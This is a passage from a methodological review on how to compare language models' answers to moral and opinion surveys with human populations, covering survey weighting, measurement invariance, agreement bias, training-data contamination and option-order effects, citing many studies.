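Two sexes, seven age bands and four levels of education already make 56 cells, and in a sample of 1,000 some of them will be almost empty. The census may also list how many people are women and how many are graduates, but not how many are both. Raking needs only the totals for each trait. The researcher adjusts the weights to match the totals for the first trait, then the second, which slightly disturbs the match on the first, and repeats the process until all the totals match. Kim traces the procedure to a 1940 paper by Deming and Stephan.

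Suppose that 400 of the 600 graduates in the example are men, as are 200 of the other 400 volunteers, and that half the population is male. The weighted sample of 1,000 should then contain 300 graduates and 500 men.

| | Volunteers | Education matched | Sex matched | Education matched again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate men | 400 | 200 | 182 | 186 |
| Graduate women | 200 | 100 | 111 | 114 |
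| Other men | 200 | 350 | 318 | 315 |
| Other women | 200 | 350 | 389 | 385 |

After three steps there are 300 graduates and 501 men, and another round or two would remove the remaining difference.

Raking requires the same assumption as post-stratification, and also assumes that the traits are related in the population as they are in the sample. In this sample, graduates are more likely than other volunteers to be men, and raking keeps that relationship. If women in the population are just as likely as men to be graduates, there should be 150 graduates of each sex, instead of 186 men and 114 women. This error affects the result if views depend on the combination of sex and education, for example if graduate women are unusually tolerant of divorce. Raking can also fail altogether in very small samples. In some of Kim's smallest samples, of around 50 people, no set of weights could satisfy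 all the totals.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, deals with small cells by estimating opinion in each of them from a statistical model. It has three steps:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the answer from traits such as age, sex, education and region.
2. Use it to estimate the answer in every cell, including cells with few respondents or none.
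3. Average the estimates, counting each cell by its share of the population.

The first step is multilevel because it combines a cell's own respondents with information from similar cells. In a simplified version, the estimate for a cell with n respondents gives a weight of n / (n + 16) to the cell's own average and the remaining weight to the estimate from similar cells. If all four respondents in a cell approve and the estimate from similar cells is 60%, the cell's estimate is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. With 400 respondents, the cell's own average would get 96% of the weight. In a real analysis, researchers use the data to estimate how much weight similar cells should get.

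Political scientists developed MRP to estimate opinion in individual US states from national polls. It could also help a researcher compare a language model with a group such as older rural women when a survey reached only a dozen of them. But the regression has to describe how opinion varies between cells, and the people in each cell who answered have to resemble those who didn't. If religion affects views on divorce and the regression leaves it out, the estimates for unusually religious cells will be too close to the average.

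In Kim's comparison, a multilevel model with 100 respondents was as accurate for small groups as simple cell averages with about 400. But the questions were about using YouTube or messaging apps, and moral views may be harder to predict from age and sex. Kim cites Buttice and Highton, who found across 89 issues that MRP's advantage depended on strong predictors and an adequate sample. Kim also found that the multilevel model's uncertainty intervals were too narrow, and that this problem worsened as the sample grew.

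Filling thin cells with simulated respondents is a bad idea if the aim is to compare a language model with people, because part of the "human" benchmark would then be language-model output. It may not improve the benchmark much either. Kim found that none of the planned ways of using simulated respondents reliably beat the multilevel model, although adding the simulated answers to that model as a predictor helped for groups the survey had missed. Kim also cites Gordon and colleagues, who weighted simulated respondents as they did their human sample and found that this did not change the remaining error in the distribution of answers.

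Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give predictions a more limited role. They predict answers for everyone in a census-sized file, then use a real survey to estimate and correct the errors in those predictions. Across 83 outcomes from two American surveys, statistical models trained on survey data raised the effective sample size for averages by about 7% to 12%, and language models raised it by less. The method still needs a survey that represents the population, because it is meant to improve precision.

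### Counting countries or counting people

Even with good weights within each country, researchers must still decide how to combine the countries. Suppose 20% of people approve of something in a country of 1,400 million, and 90% approve in a country of 10 million. Average approval is 55% if each country counts equally, but about 20.5% (289 million out of 1,410 million) if each person does.

Both figures are correct, but they support different claims. The 20.5% supports a statement about "humans" or "most people", since it is how often people chosen at random from the two countries' combined population would approve. The 55% supports a statement about how national publics differ, or about the average country. Cross-cultural researchers often want to make the second kind of statement, because they treat each society as one observation and don't want two or three very populous countries to dominate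 the result.

Researchers can also get a third figure by accident if they pool all the respondents. If a survey interviewed 3,000 people in the large country and 1,000 in the small one, pooling gives 37.5%. This figure represents neither the combined population nor the average country, and it would change if the pollster could afford more interviews in one of them. Pooling the respondents of Pew's 2013 survey would give China less than five times Japan's influence, although China has about ten times as many people.

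The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after measuring the distance. A model at 60% approval is only 5 points from the equal-country average of 55%, but it is 40 points from one country and 30 from the other, an average distance of 35 points. A claim that a model is close to countries on average should be based on the average distance, because averaging the countries' answers first lets their disagreements cancel out.

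Correlations usually involve a choice of weights as well, even if it is unstated. A study that correlates a model's scores with national averages normally counts every country equally, regardless of population. A high correlation therefore shows that the model's scores track those averages across countries, but it can't show that the model agrees with most of the world's people.

### The Moral Stereotyping study

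Adjusting for age and sex is one of the most common corrections to an online sample, and a large study of moral values shows its uses and limits. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT models can estimate the moral values of 48 countries. The sample size is 93,198 people in the preprint, but 90,802 in their conference abstract, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (2026), and in reports on the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

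On a scale of 1 to 5, the participants rated statements about six values: Care, Equality, Proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), Loyalty, Authority and Purity. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the researchers used World Bank figures to adjust the human data to each country's age and sex distribution. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and other versions to predict how the average person from each country would respond, rather than to give their default answers. They repeated each question ten times and collected 103,680 answers.

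Zewail and colleagues found that the models systematically overestimated some values, especially Care, and underestimated others, especially Purity. They also found signs that GPT models overestimate overall moral concern in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimate it in some non-Western ones, such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan reports that the models also tended to overestimate Authority in Western countries and to underestimate Equality in most countries. The researchers measured each country's overall error as the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared errors on the six values. By this measure, the models were least accurate in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

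The researchers tested two other explanations for the result: the language of the questions and the choice of moral theory. They surveyed 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries in local languages and asked the models the questions in the same languages. They also repeated the comparison with a different theory of morality, using data from 63 countries in 29 languages. The models underestimated non-Western moral values both times, so neither explanation seems to account for the result.

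Adjusting for age was sensible because some of these values vary with age. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) studied 835 Americans and 1,659 Britons. The oldest participants scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher than the youngest on a group of values that includes Authority and Purity. Care hardly changed with age, though women scored higher on it than men. If people elsewhere follow the same pattern, a sample with too many young people will understate Purity and make a model's underestimate of it look smaller than it is. The age adjustment corrects for this but makes little difference to Care.

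The adjustment doesn't correct for education or internet access. Suppose the 1,000 volunteers in the earlier example already had the right mix of ages and sexes in each educational group. Their age and sex weights would all be 1, and the figure would stay at 68% instead of falling to 59%. Internet access is even harder to correct for, because an online survey can't reach people who are offline. If 40% of a country's adults are online and average 3.6 on Purity, while the other 60% average 4.2, the true average is 3.96. A model's estimate of 3.3 would then be 0.66 too low, but the online survey would show a gap of only 0.3.

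In this invented case, a better sample would strengthen the finding about Purity. That effect seems more likely if less educated and less connected people care more about Purity. But people who volunteer for a survey about morality may be unusually concerned with morality, which would make the human averages too high and explain part of the models' apparent underestimate. Weighting by age and sex can't distinguish between these possibilities.

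Internet access also varies between countries, so the human figures are probably least reliable in some of the places where the models seem least accurate. Mohammad Atari, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that AI may estimate moral values more accurately in countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. Almost everyone in those countries is online, so better human samples may explain part of this pattern. Given the size of the study and the two replications, the evidence that GPT models misjudge Care and Purity is fairly strong, but the size of the error in a country like Nigeria is much less certain.

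### What published comparisons do

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from 1,498 questions in Pew's American Trends Panel. Its formula gives each respondent a weight, which can be the same for everyone or come from the survey. The paper used Pew's weights, both for the American public and for each of 60 demographic groups. These weights account for more traits than age and sex, so the human answers are about as representative as an online survey allows.

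*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. Its formula divides the number of respondents in a country who chose an option by the number who answered the question, with no term for survey weights. It scores each country separately, which avoids deciding how much each country should count. But a country's score can still be wrong if its sample contains too many city dwellers or graduates.

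Mohammadi and colleagues left out the survey weights in their two 2025 papers. The percentages in Pew's published tables are already weighted, but anyone who works from the individual responses has to apply the weights. Many of the papers in Sen and colleagues' review define no target population, so there are no population shares for weights to match.

Omitting weights often does little harm, but it is hard to know when. In the Korean survey that Kim used, weighted and unweighted figures for small groups differed by 2 points on average and by as much as 13. The differences between groups in these studies can also be small. Santurkar and colleagues score similarity from 0 to 1, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 with very conservative Americans and 0.721 with liberals. On a question with two options, the 9-point shift in the worked example would change the score by up to 0.09, which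 is more than the 0.06 difference between those two groups. Errors on separate questions partly cancel out, unless the sample leans the same way on most of them.

Missing weights are unlikely to explain why studies often find that models agree more closely with Western countries than with others. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) found this pattern when it compared 20 models with World Values Survey and Pew data. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) similarly found that a multilingual model agreed best with WEIRD countries. Unweighted samples in poorer countries often contain too many educated city dwellers. If those people's views are closer to Western ones, leaving out the weights would make the model look closer to these countries than it is and understate the gap.

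## Choosing questions that measure the same thing in every group

Even a perfectly weighted survey can give a false comparison if a question works differently across groups. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group compared. Researchers usually check for invariance between countries, but the same problem arises when they compare people with a language model.

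### How two equal groups can look different

Researchers often combine several questions into a score for something they can't observe directly, such as how much a person cares about loyalty. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard model of how such a trait leads to an answer:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer expected from someone whose trait is zero, so it includes anything that raises or lowers a whole group's answers regardless of the trait. The error covers everything else that affects one person's answer.

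One widely used moral questionnaire includes the statement "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon." Suppose people in two countries have the same average loyalty, 3, and the loading is 0.7 in both. Country A has a volunteer army, and its intercept is 1.0. Country B has conscription, so people there agree more readily because they are thinking of a legal duty, and its intercept is 1.6. The average answer is 1.0 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.1 in Country A and 1.6 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.7 in Country B. The 0.6-point difference comes entirely from the intercepts. If a model's average answer is 3.2, a researcher might conclude that its loyalty matches Country A's better than Country B's, although the two countries are equally loyal.

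Unequal loadings can make a real difference in loyalty look small. If the loading were 0.7 in Country A but only 0.2 in Country B, the statement would barely separate loyal from disloyal people in Country B.

Researchers usually test for invariance by fitting the model to all groups at once, then forcing more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups and checking whether the fit gets noticeably worse.

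| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with which trait | The overall structure of the answers |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait relates to other things, such as age or religion |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Group averages |

The strictest definition, which Sühr and colleagues take from a 1993 paper by Meredith, requires people with the same level of the trait to have the same distribution of answers regardless of their group.

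Invariance matters when a researcher makes a claim about the loyalty, tolerance or moral values behind people's answers. A researcher who claims only that a model and Germans give similar answers to one question about divorce doesn't need it, because that claim involves no hidden trait.

### Moral questionnaires across countries

Many studies of models' moral views use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which is based on the theory that moral judgments draw on a few basic concerns. The original version has 30 items on five of these concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

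*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reviews how well the Moral Foundations Questionnaire has performed. Its five-part structure fitted people's answers better than simpler alternatives, but still fell well below the usual standards of fit. In most of the less WEIRD populations, the care and fairness items were especially poor at measuring one thing consistently. A 20-item version tested in 27 countries lacked the invariance needed to compare those countries, and another study found that raw scores from Iran and the United States were not comparable.

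*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports a test that found the same five concerns in all 30 societies studied, but the questions' loadings on those concerns differed between WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures. This is configural invariance without metric invariance, which isn't enough to compare the average scores of, say, Canada and Kenya.

Atari and colleagues developed a revised questionnaire partly to address these problems. It splits fairness into equality and proportionality, which gives the six values that Zewail and colleagues used in their 48-country study of GPT models. Atari and colleagues' main test of the revision had 3,902 participants in 19 populations, about 205 in each, and they conclude that the revision performs well across cultures. One of their methods, alignment, looks for a solution in which most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal. The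 revision is therefore the better choice for comparing countries, but small differences between their averages still deserve caution.

Indices built from the World Values Survey have a similar problem. In 2016, Alemán and Woods questioned whether the survey's value orientations are comparable between countries. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a later analysis of the emancipative values index, which combines questions on autonomy, choice, equality and having a voice. In that analysis, the index as a whole lacked invariance across countries and cultural zones, and only the part on personal choice, which covers divorce, abortion and homosexuality, was equivalent.

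### Does failing the test matter?

Christian Welzel, who created the emancipative values index, argued with his colleagues in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* that the problem of non-invariance is exaggerated. Didenko and colleagues summarize their position as saying that strict invariance is too demanding for comparative research. Meuleman and colleagues replied that ignoring violations of invariance distorts the conclusions.

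Some failures are harmless, because with thousands of respondents a statistical test can detect tiny differences between countries. If one of six questions has an intercept 0.1 higher in one country, that country's average over the six rises by less than 0.02. An index that fails the test can also be useful if countries' scores correlate with other things as the theory predicts.

But a good correlation across 50 countries doesn't show that any particular country's score is right. Two of the 50 could be badly wrong without changing the correlation much. If all six questions have intercepts 0.3 higher in one country, the errors don't cancel, and the country's average is 0.3 too high. Welzel's position therefore seems reasonable for broad patterns, such as whether richer countries are more permissive. It gives less support to the typical claim about language models, that a model is closer to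 one country than another, because that claim depends on individual countries' scores.

### Agreement bias

People and models can also differ in how they use the answer scale. Some respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of content, a tendency called agreement bias or acquiescence. Psychologists detect it by mixing forward-worded items with reverse-worded ones. In a test of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-worded and "I keep my cool" is reverse-worded. An anxious person agrees that they worry and disagrees that they keep their cool, while someone with a strong agreement bias agrees with both.

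*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) measured the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content in three early chatbots. On its scale, a respondent who strongly agreed with everything would score 4. People averaged close to zero, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each scored about 1.5.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) ran a much larger test. They gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models (46 open and 10 proprietary), treating each model as one respondent and asking each item in a fresh chat. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people. About half the items for each of the five personality traits were reverse-worded.

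For each respondent, Meyer and colleagues averaged the answers to forward-worded and reverse-worded items separately, then correlated the two averages across respondents. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high average on one kind of item have a low average on the other, and positive if they differ mainly in response bias. The correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82 for people and between +0.61 and +0.81 for models.

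Didenko and colleagues cite these correlations together with another striking pair of figures, that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models but only 9–16% of the variation between people. The percentages are not separate evidence, because Meyer and colleagues calculated them from the correlations:

share due to bias = (1 + correlation) / 2

A correlation of +0.61 gives 81%, and one of −0.82 gives 9%.

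The same averages can separate trait from bias for a single respondent. Suppose a model averages 4.2 on forward-worded items and 3.8 on reverse-worded ones, on a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3. Half the difference between the averages is 0.2, and adding that to the midpoint gives a trait estimate of 3.2. The mean of the two averages is 4.0, one point above the midpoint, so the bias is 1.0. With only the forward-worded items, the researcher would have reported a trait of 4.2.

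Meyer and colleagues extended the comparison to 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk. When nearly all of an instrument's items were worded in the same direction, models looked very consistent, with reliability coefficients of 0.85 to 0.96. On instruments that balanced items worded in opposite directions, reliability fell to about zero. Researchers normally take a high reliability coefficient as a sign that a test measures something real, but here it mostly reflected the lack of reverse-worded items.

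"Agreement bias" is a slightly misleading name for what the study found, since some models leaned toward disagreement. The bias was smaller in proprietary models. On two of the five personality traits it was no larger than the median person's, and on two others it was about twice as large. The study didn't include moral questions. The 81–90% figure describes differences between models, not how much of any one model's answer is bias.

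Still, the result is a serious concern for moral surveys because many have no reverse-worded items. In the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, agreeing with any of the 36 statements indicates support for a value, so a model that tends to agree would appear to care strongly about all six values. The World Values Survey's questions about whether acts are justifiable all use higher numbers to mean more justifiable, so a model that favors high numbers would look permissive about everything from divorce to bribery. Researchers can add reversed versions of the questions, but they would need to collect new human answers. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items, which would be cheaper but is untested.

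### Should models take human tests at all?

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop giving models human tests and develop new ones for them. They compare using human tests on models to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose a test's items and work out what its scores mean using answers from a particular human population. A model isn't a member of that population, and the trait being tested may not exist in models or may take a different form.

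A human-like average is weak evidence of a human-like trait. People's average personality scores are often near the middle of the scale, and a program could match them by answering 4 to every item on a balanced five-point test. It would score 4 on the forward-worded half and, after reversal, 2 on the other half, for an average of 3.

Some moral items work differently for models than for people. Eight of the 36 statements in the revised questionnaire describe the respondent's own feelings, such as being pained when someone ignores another person's needs. Developers may train a model to deny having feelings, which would lower its answers to these statements regardless of its other moral judgments. None of the eight is about authority, so the effect would also distort the balance between the six values. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gives some evidence of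 this effect. Across 50 models and 45 questionnaires, a single component explained 47.1% of the variation in scores, and it partly reflected how readily a model endorsed statements about subjective states and bodily experiences.

The obvious next step would be to test for invariance between people and models, but it is unclear how. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual methods need a sample of individuals who differ meaningfully from one another. Nobody has established what a proper sample of models would be. Asking one model 100 times still samples only one model, and giving it 100 personas makes the result depend on the personas.

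These objections are strong against the claim that a model "has" a certain level of loyalty, but weaker against using the test only to describe answers. If a model's answer is "agree" when asked whether children should learn respect for authority, and most Swedes answer "disagree", their answers differ, whatever the cause. That difference may matter in practice because people ask models moral questions. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, argues that it is useful to document how models' judgments differ from people's because people will treat models as if they were moral agents.

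Jung and colleagues also found that some of the models' scores were related as theory predicts. Across 17 models, higher racism scores went with higher sexism scores (a correlation of 0.47), and higher fairness scores went with lower hostile sexism scores (−0.37). A general tendency to agree wouldn't easily explain the negative correlation. But with 17 models, a correlation has to be about 0.48 in either direction for the usual two-sided test to distinguish it from zero, so this is only modest support.

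### How the choice of questions decides the answer

A researcher can make a model look close to almost everyone by asking about abstract values. Nearly all people agree that it is good to care for those who suffer, and nearly all models give the same answer. Countries disagree about issues such as abortion and homosexuality, and questions on these show larger distances between models and people. GPT-3 matched online workers' ratings more closely than it matched World Values Survey averages, which is probably an example of this difference. The European Social Survey covers both general values and specific issues, so researchers can use it to check whether their result depends on which kind of question they ask.

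Questions about abstract values and questions about specific issues support different claims. A model and a group can agree on abstract values without agreeing about what to do when those values conflict. A model that disagrees with a group about abortion may still give weight to the values each side appeals to. A study of "moral views" in general needs both kinds of question and should report their results separately.

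A translated statement can be stronger or milder than the original, which changes its intercept. In a study of six models in five languages, Didenko and colleagues found that changing the language often moved a model's answers more than switching to another model did. If Germans answered in German, it makes sense to give the model the same German text, and to try English as well to measure the effect of language. Small changes to the prompt around the question can also alter the answer.

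Rewording a survey question can make a model less likely to recognize it, but the model is then answering a different question from the one people answered. Rewording may also make the answers less stable. Didenko and colleagues cite Nguyen and Ahmad, who found that restoring the original survey wording reduced the noise-to-signal ratio of their most unstable item from 1.45 to 0.95.

GYROval, for example, uses entirely new items. It has 224 situations with two acceptable courses of action, each representing one end of a value dimension, and Didenko and colleagues gave it to 20 models. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable across topics, roles, languages and sampling settings, even when their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. But a stable ranking doesn't prove that the test measures values. In 129 of the 141 situations where Didenko and colleagues could classify the options automatically,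 the choice that counted toward the score came second, and the main test never swapped the order. A model that consistently preferred the second option would therefore get a steady, high score. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but the records don't give its size.

No people have taken the GYROval test. It can therefore compare models with one another but can't show which population they resemble.

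### Questions and results in the training data

Popular questionnaires are widely available online, so models have probably seen them in training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models' knowledge of four of them, including the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

The models were poor at reproducing the questionnaire's wording. When Han and colleagues gave them only an item's number and asked for the text, their answers had an average similarity of 0.17 to the real item. A general definition of the moral foundation would have scored 0.30. The models filled in a missing keyword correctly 35% of the time, compared with 57% for the Portrait Values Questionnaire, another popular test. But they were nearly perfect at naming the foundation that each item measures. They could also aim for a particular score, missing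 it by 0.68 points on average, compared with 2.17 for random answers.

Han and colleagues treat all of these as signs of contamination, but the last two may have another explanation. A model could still classify an item about cruelty under "care" even if the questionnaire was not in its training data. Either explanation is a problem for a moral survey, because a model that can identify what a question measures might give the answer its developers would approve of.

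The study didn't test whether models had memorized published survey results, which would matter more for predicted answers than for default ones. A model could estimate Egyptians' views on divorce accurately because it had seen Pew's 2013 table, but fail on a question Pew had never asked. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model's accuracy on old results with its accuracy on surveys published after its training data ends.

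### Two comparisons with human answers

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire to six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. He told them to answer as someone from each of 19 countries, 50 times per country, and compared the results with Atari and colleagues' human data. He concluded that models understate moral differences between cultures and represent Western countries better than others.

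The average distance from the human answers ranged from 0.82 for the smaller Qwen model to 3.49 for the smaller Mistral model. Japan was farthest from the models overall, at 2.97, and South Africa was closest, at 1.24. Münker describes these distances as mean absolute differences on a scale from 1 to 5, so none should exceed 4. Seven of the 114 do, with the largest at 4.79, which makes the numbers hard to interpret.

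Taken at face value, the distances also give little support to the claim about Western countries. The five African countries average 1.42 and the five European ones 1.57. Belgium, France, Ireland, Switzerland and New Zealand together average 1.60, compared with 1.63 for all the other countries except Japan.

The evidence for flattening is also mixed. Münker tested whether each model's answers to each of the 36 items differed between countries. The smaller Mistral model's answers didn't differ significantly on 34 of the items, but the smaller Qwen model's answers differed significantly on 34.

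Response bias might explain part of the pattern. The smaller Llama model was closest to Egypt (0.62) and farthest from Japan (3.84), while the smaller Mistral model was closest to Japan (1.71) and farthest from Egypt (4.79). We would expect this if Egyptians and the Llama model tended to give high answers to everything, and Japanese people and the Mistral model tended to give low answers. Egyptians may really care more about all six values, or they may use the scale differently. Without reverse-worded items, we can't tell which from the data.

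Kirgis avoided some of these problems by asking about specific acts. He gave 116 short scenarios to 21 models from six companies. Each scenario described a violation of one moral foundation or of a social convention, and he asked for a default rating from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). He compared the ratings with those of Americans in a 2015 study. He calls that sample nationally representative but says it came from Qualtrics, an online survey company, so how participants were recruited needs checking before anyone extends the result to all American adults.

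On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity (another name for purity) as less serious. The biggest gap was on loyalty. For most companies, the larger and newer models were farther from the human ratings. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

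A general preference for high or low numbers can't produce this result, because it would move all the ratings in the same direction. That makes Kirgis's comparison more convincing than one based on overall distance. But the scenarios may measure different things in people and models. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year, which is disloyal but also candid. Kirgis suggests that models may be lenient about disloyalty because developers train them to value honesty, which often conflicts with loyalty in these scenarios. New scenarios in which someone betrays a group by lying would help test this. If the gap on loyalty disappeared, the original scenarios would have been measuring the models' attitude to honesty as well.

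## Getting a stable answer from the model

A model may answer the same question differently when the researcher reverses the options, changes the instructions or asks again. Some of these shifts are as large as the differences between countries.

### Ways to obtain an answer

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a prompt lists four answers to the divorce question, and the model assigns probabilities of 2% to "A" (never), 10% to "B" (rarely), 58% to "C" (sometimes) and 30% to "D" (always).

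Researchers can record a model's next-token probabilities directly, as Santurkar and colleagues did for OpinionQA. A single call then gives the whole distribution of responses. But companies often reveal probabilities for only the most likely tokens, or for none, and the most probable first token often doesn't match what the model writes when it can answer freely.

Researchers can also take only the model's most likely answer by setting its temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to zero. The model in the example would then answer "sometimes" every time, and the 42% on the other options would disappear from the data. Even at temperature zero, the output can vary. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts.

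With repeated sampling, the researcher keeps the temperature above zero and asks the same question many times. A hundred runs would give about 58 answers of "sometimes". This is the usual way to estimate a model's probabilities when they are hidden.

The model can also reason before it answers, as many current models do by default. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning switched on and off. The yes-or-no verdict changed for 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model. The amount of reasoning varied widely, though, from an average of 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Reasoning doesn't reliably remove bias either. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models showed a stronger preference for options in certain positions when they had to explain their reasoning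 first.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of getting answers from a model, using ten open models and 32 million simulated answers to political surveys. The researchers reversed the answer options or replaced their full text with letters, then measured how well a model's answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the largest models, using next-token probabilities scored 0.27, making the model pick one of the permitted answers scored 0.74, and letting it write freely and then classifying the text scored 0.76. Each prompt steered the model by describing a person whose answer it had to predict, so the figures may differ for default answers. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about early studies that relied on next-token probabilities. According to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey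 Questions* (2026), it also matters whether researchers take the model's most likely answer or sample its answers.

### Why 1,000 runs are not 1,000 respondents

Running one prompt a thousand times samples the model's own probabilities under that prompt. In the divorce example, this would put the share of "sometimes" at 58%, give or take about 3 points, for that model and that wording only. We can use the answers of a thousand randomly chosen Germans, who differ in age, religion and experience, to estimate the views of Germans who weren't interviewed, but running a model more times gives us no information about people.

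Repeated runs also don't vary the way people do. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time. It answered "A" in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. They then had it answer survey questions as invented Americans, 50 times for each combination of person and question. In 57% of the combinations, it gave the same answer all 50 times.

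GPT-4o matched Americans' survey answers much better when Jang and colleagues asked it to predict the distribution of those answers than when they steered it to answer as 100 invented people and pooled the results. On average, 22% of the predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real survey, compared with 46% of the pooled answers. A researcher who wants a prediction should therefore ask for it directly.

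*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) compares the model to a call center with a fixed pool of human agents, where each call reaches one of them at random. If the pool contains 20 people, 1,000 calls can't reveal more about the public than those 20 people know.

Pooling repeated answers to different questions causes a similar error. Suppose a researcher asks 20 questions 50 times each and treats the result as 1,000 independent answers. Kish's design effect gives the factor by which this overstates the sample:

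design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ is 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 0.9 × 49 = 45.1, and the 1,000 answers are worth about 22 independent ones.

### Option order and random answers

The best-known warning about option order comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, employment and health insurance, and recorded the next-token probabilities. All the models favored the answer labeled "A", the smaller ones especially strongly.

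To remove this bias, they asked each question with the options in many different orders and averaged the results. The answers of base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, became almost uniform, with each option about equally likely. We would expect this if the answers depended on the label rather than the content, because a program that always picks "A" also gives exactly uniform results once each option has been listed as "A" equally often. The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more between questions but were still closer to uniform than to the answers of the US population or of any state. Even GPT-4, the closest to the census, was nearer to it than to uniform answers on only 6 of the 25 questions.

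This can produce a false finding about whom a model represents. Suppose one group splits 50–50 on a question and another splits 80–20. A program that answers at random matches the first group perfectly and is 30 points from the second. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the surveys used in OpinionQA and in the global study by Durmus and colleagues. Models scored as most similar to the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to low-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Those groups also had the most evenly spread answers.

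The census result has two weaknesses. A model has no sex or health insurance, so an even spread may be a reasonable response to such questions. KL divergence, the measure of distance used, also heavily penalizes a model for choosing options that few people choose. If a model splits 80–20 and the population splits 99–1, the model is 19 percentage points from the population and 30 from an even split, but its KL divergence is 0.43 from the population and only 0.19 from the even split. The repeat on opinion surveys asked about attitudes and used the earlier studies' measures, so it is stronger evidence for anyone studying moral views.

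The newest models in the 2024 revision of the paper were GPT-4 and Llama 3, but later studies still find order effects, especially in small models. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) gave World Values Survey questions to nine models and found that they favored the last option. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, reversing the scale moved a small model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean toward "No" on yes-or-no questions, though larger and instruction-tuned models were generally less biased.

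Recent large models give much steadier verdicts on moral questions. Madur's study tested five models, all released by April 2026. When each scenario was repeated three times, each model varied its verdict on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios, and it gave the same verdict to both versions of at least nine out of ten paraphrased pairs. None of these later studies repeats the comparison with the census, so the finding about uniform answers applies to models up to 2024. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that instruction-tuned models have the opposite problem of repeating one answer over and over.

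A model that answers consistently in one format may still answer differently in another. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used five kinds of prompt to ask eight models, most of them from 2026, about outcomes such as being shut down or losing their memory. Five models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis, and 87.6% of the variation in how they ranked the outcomes depended on the kind of prompt. The study wasn't about moral views, but researchers who study those also use forced choices and rating scales.

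### Stability, extrapolation and steering

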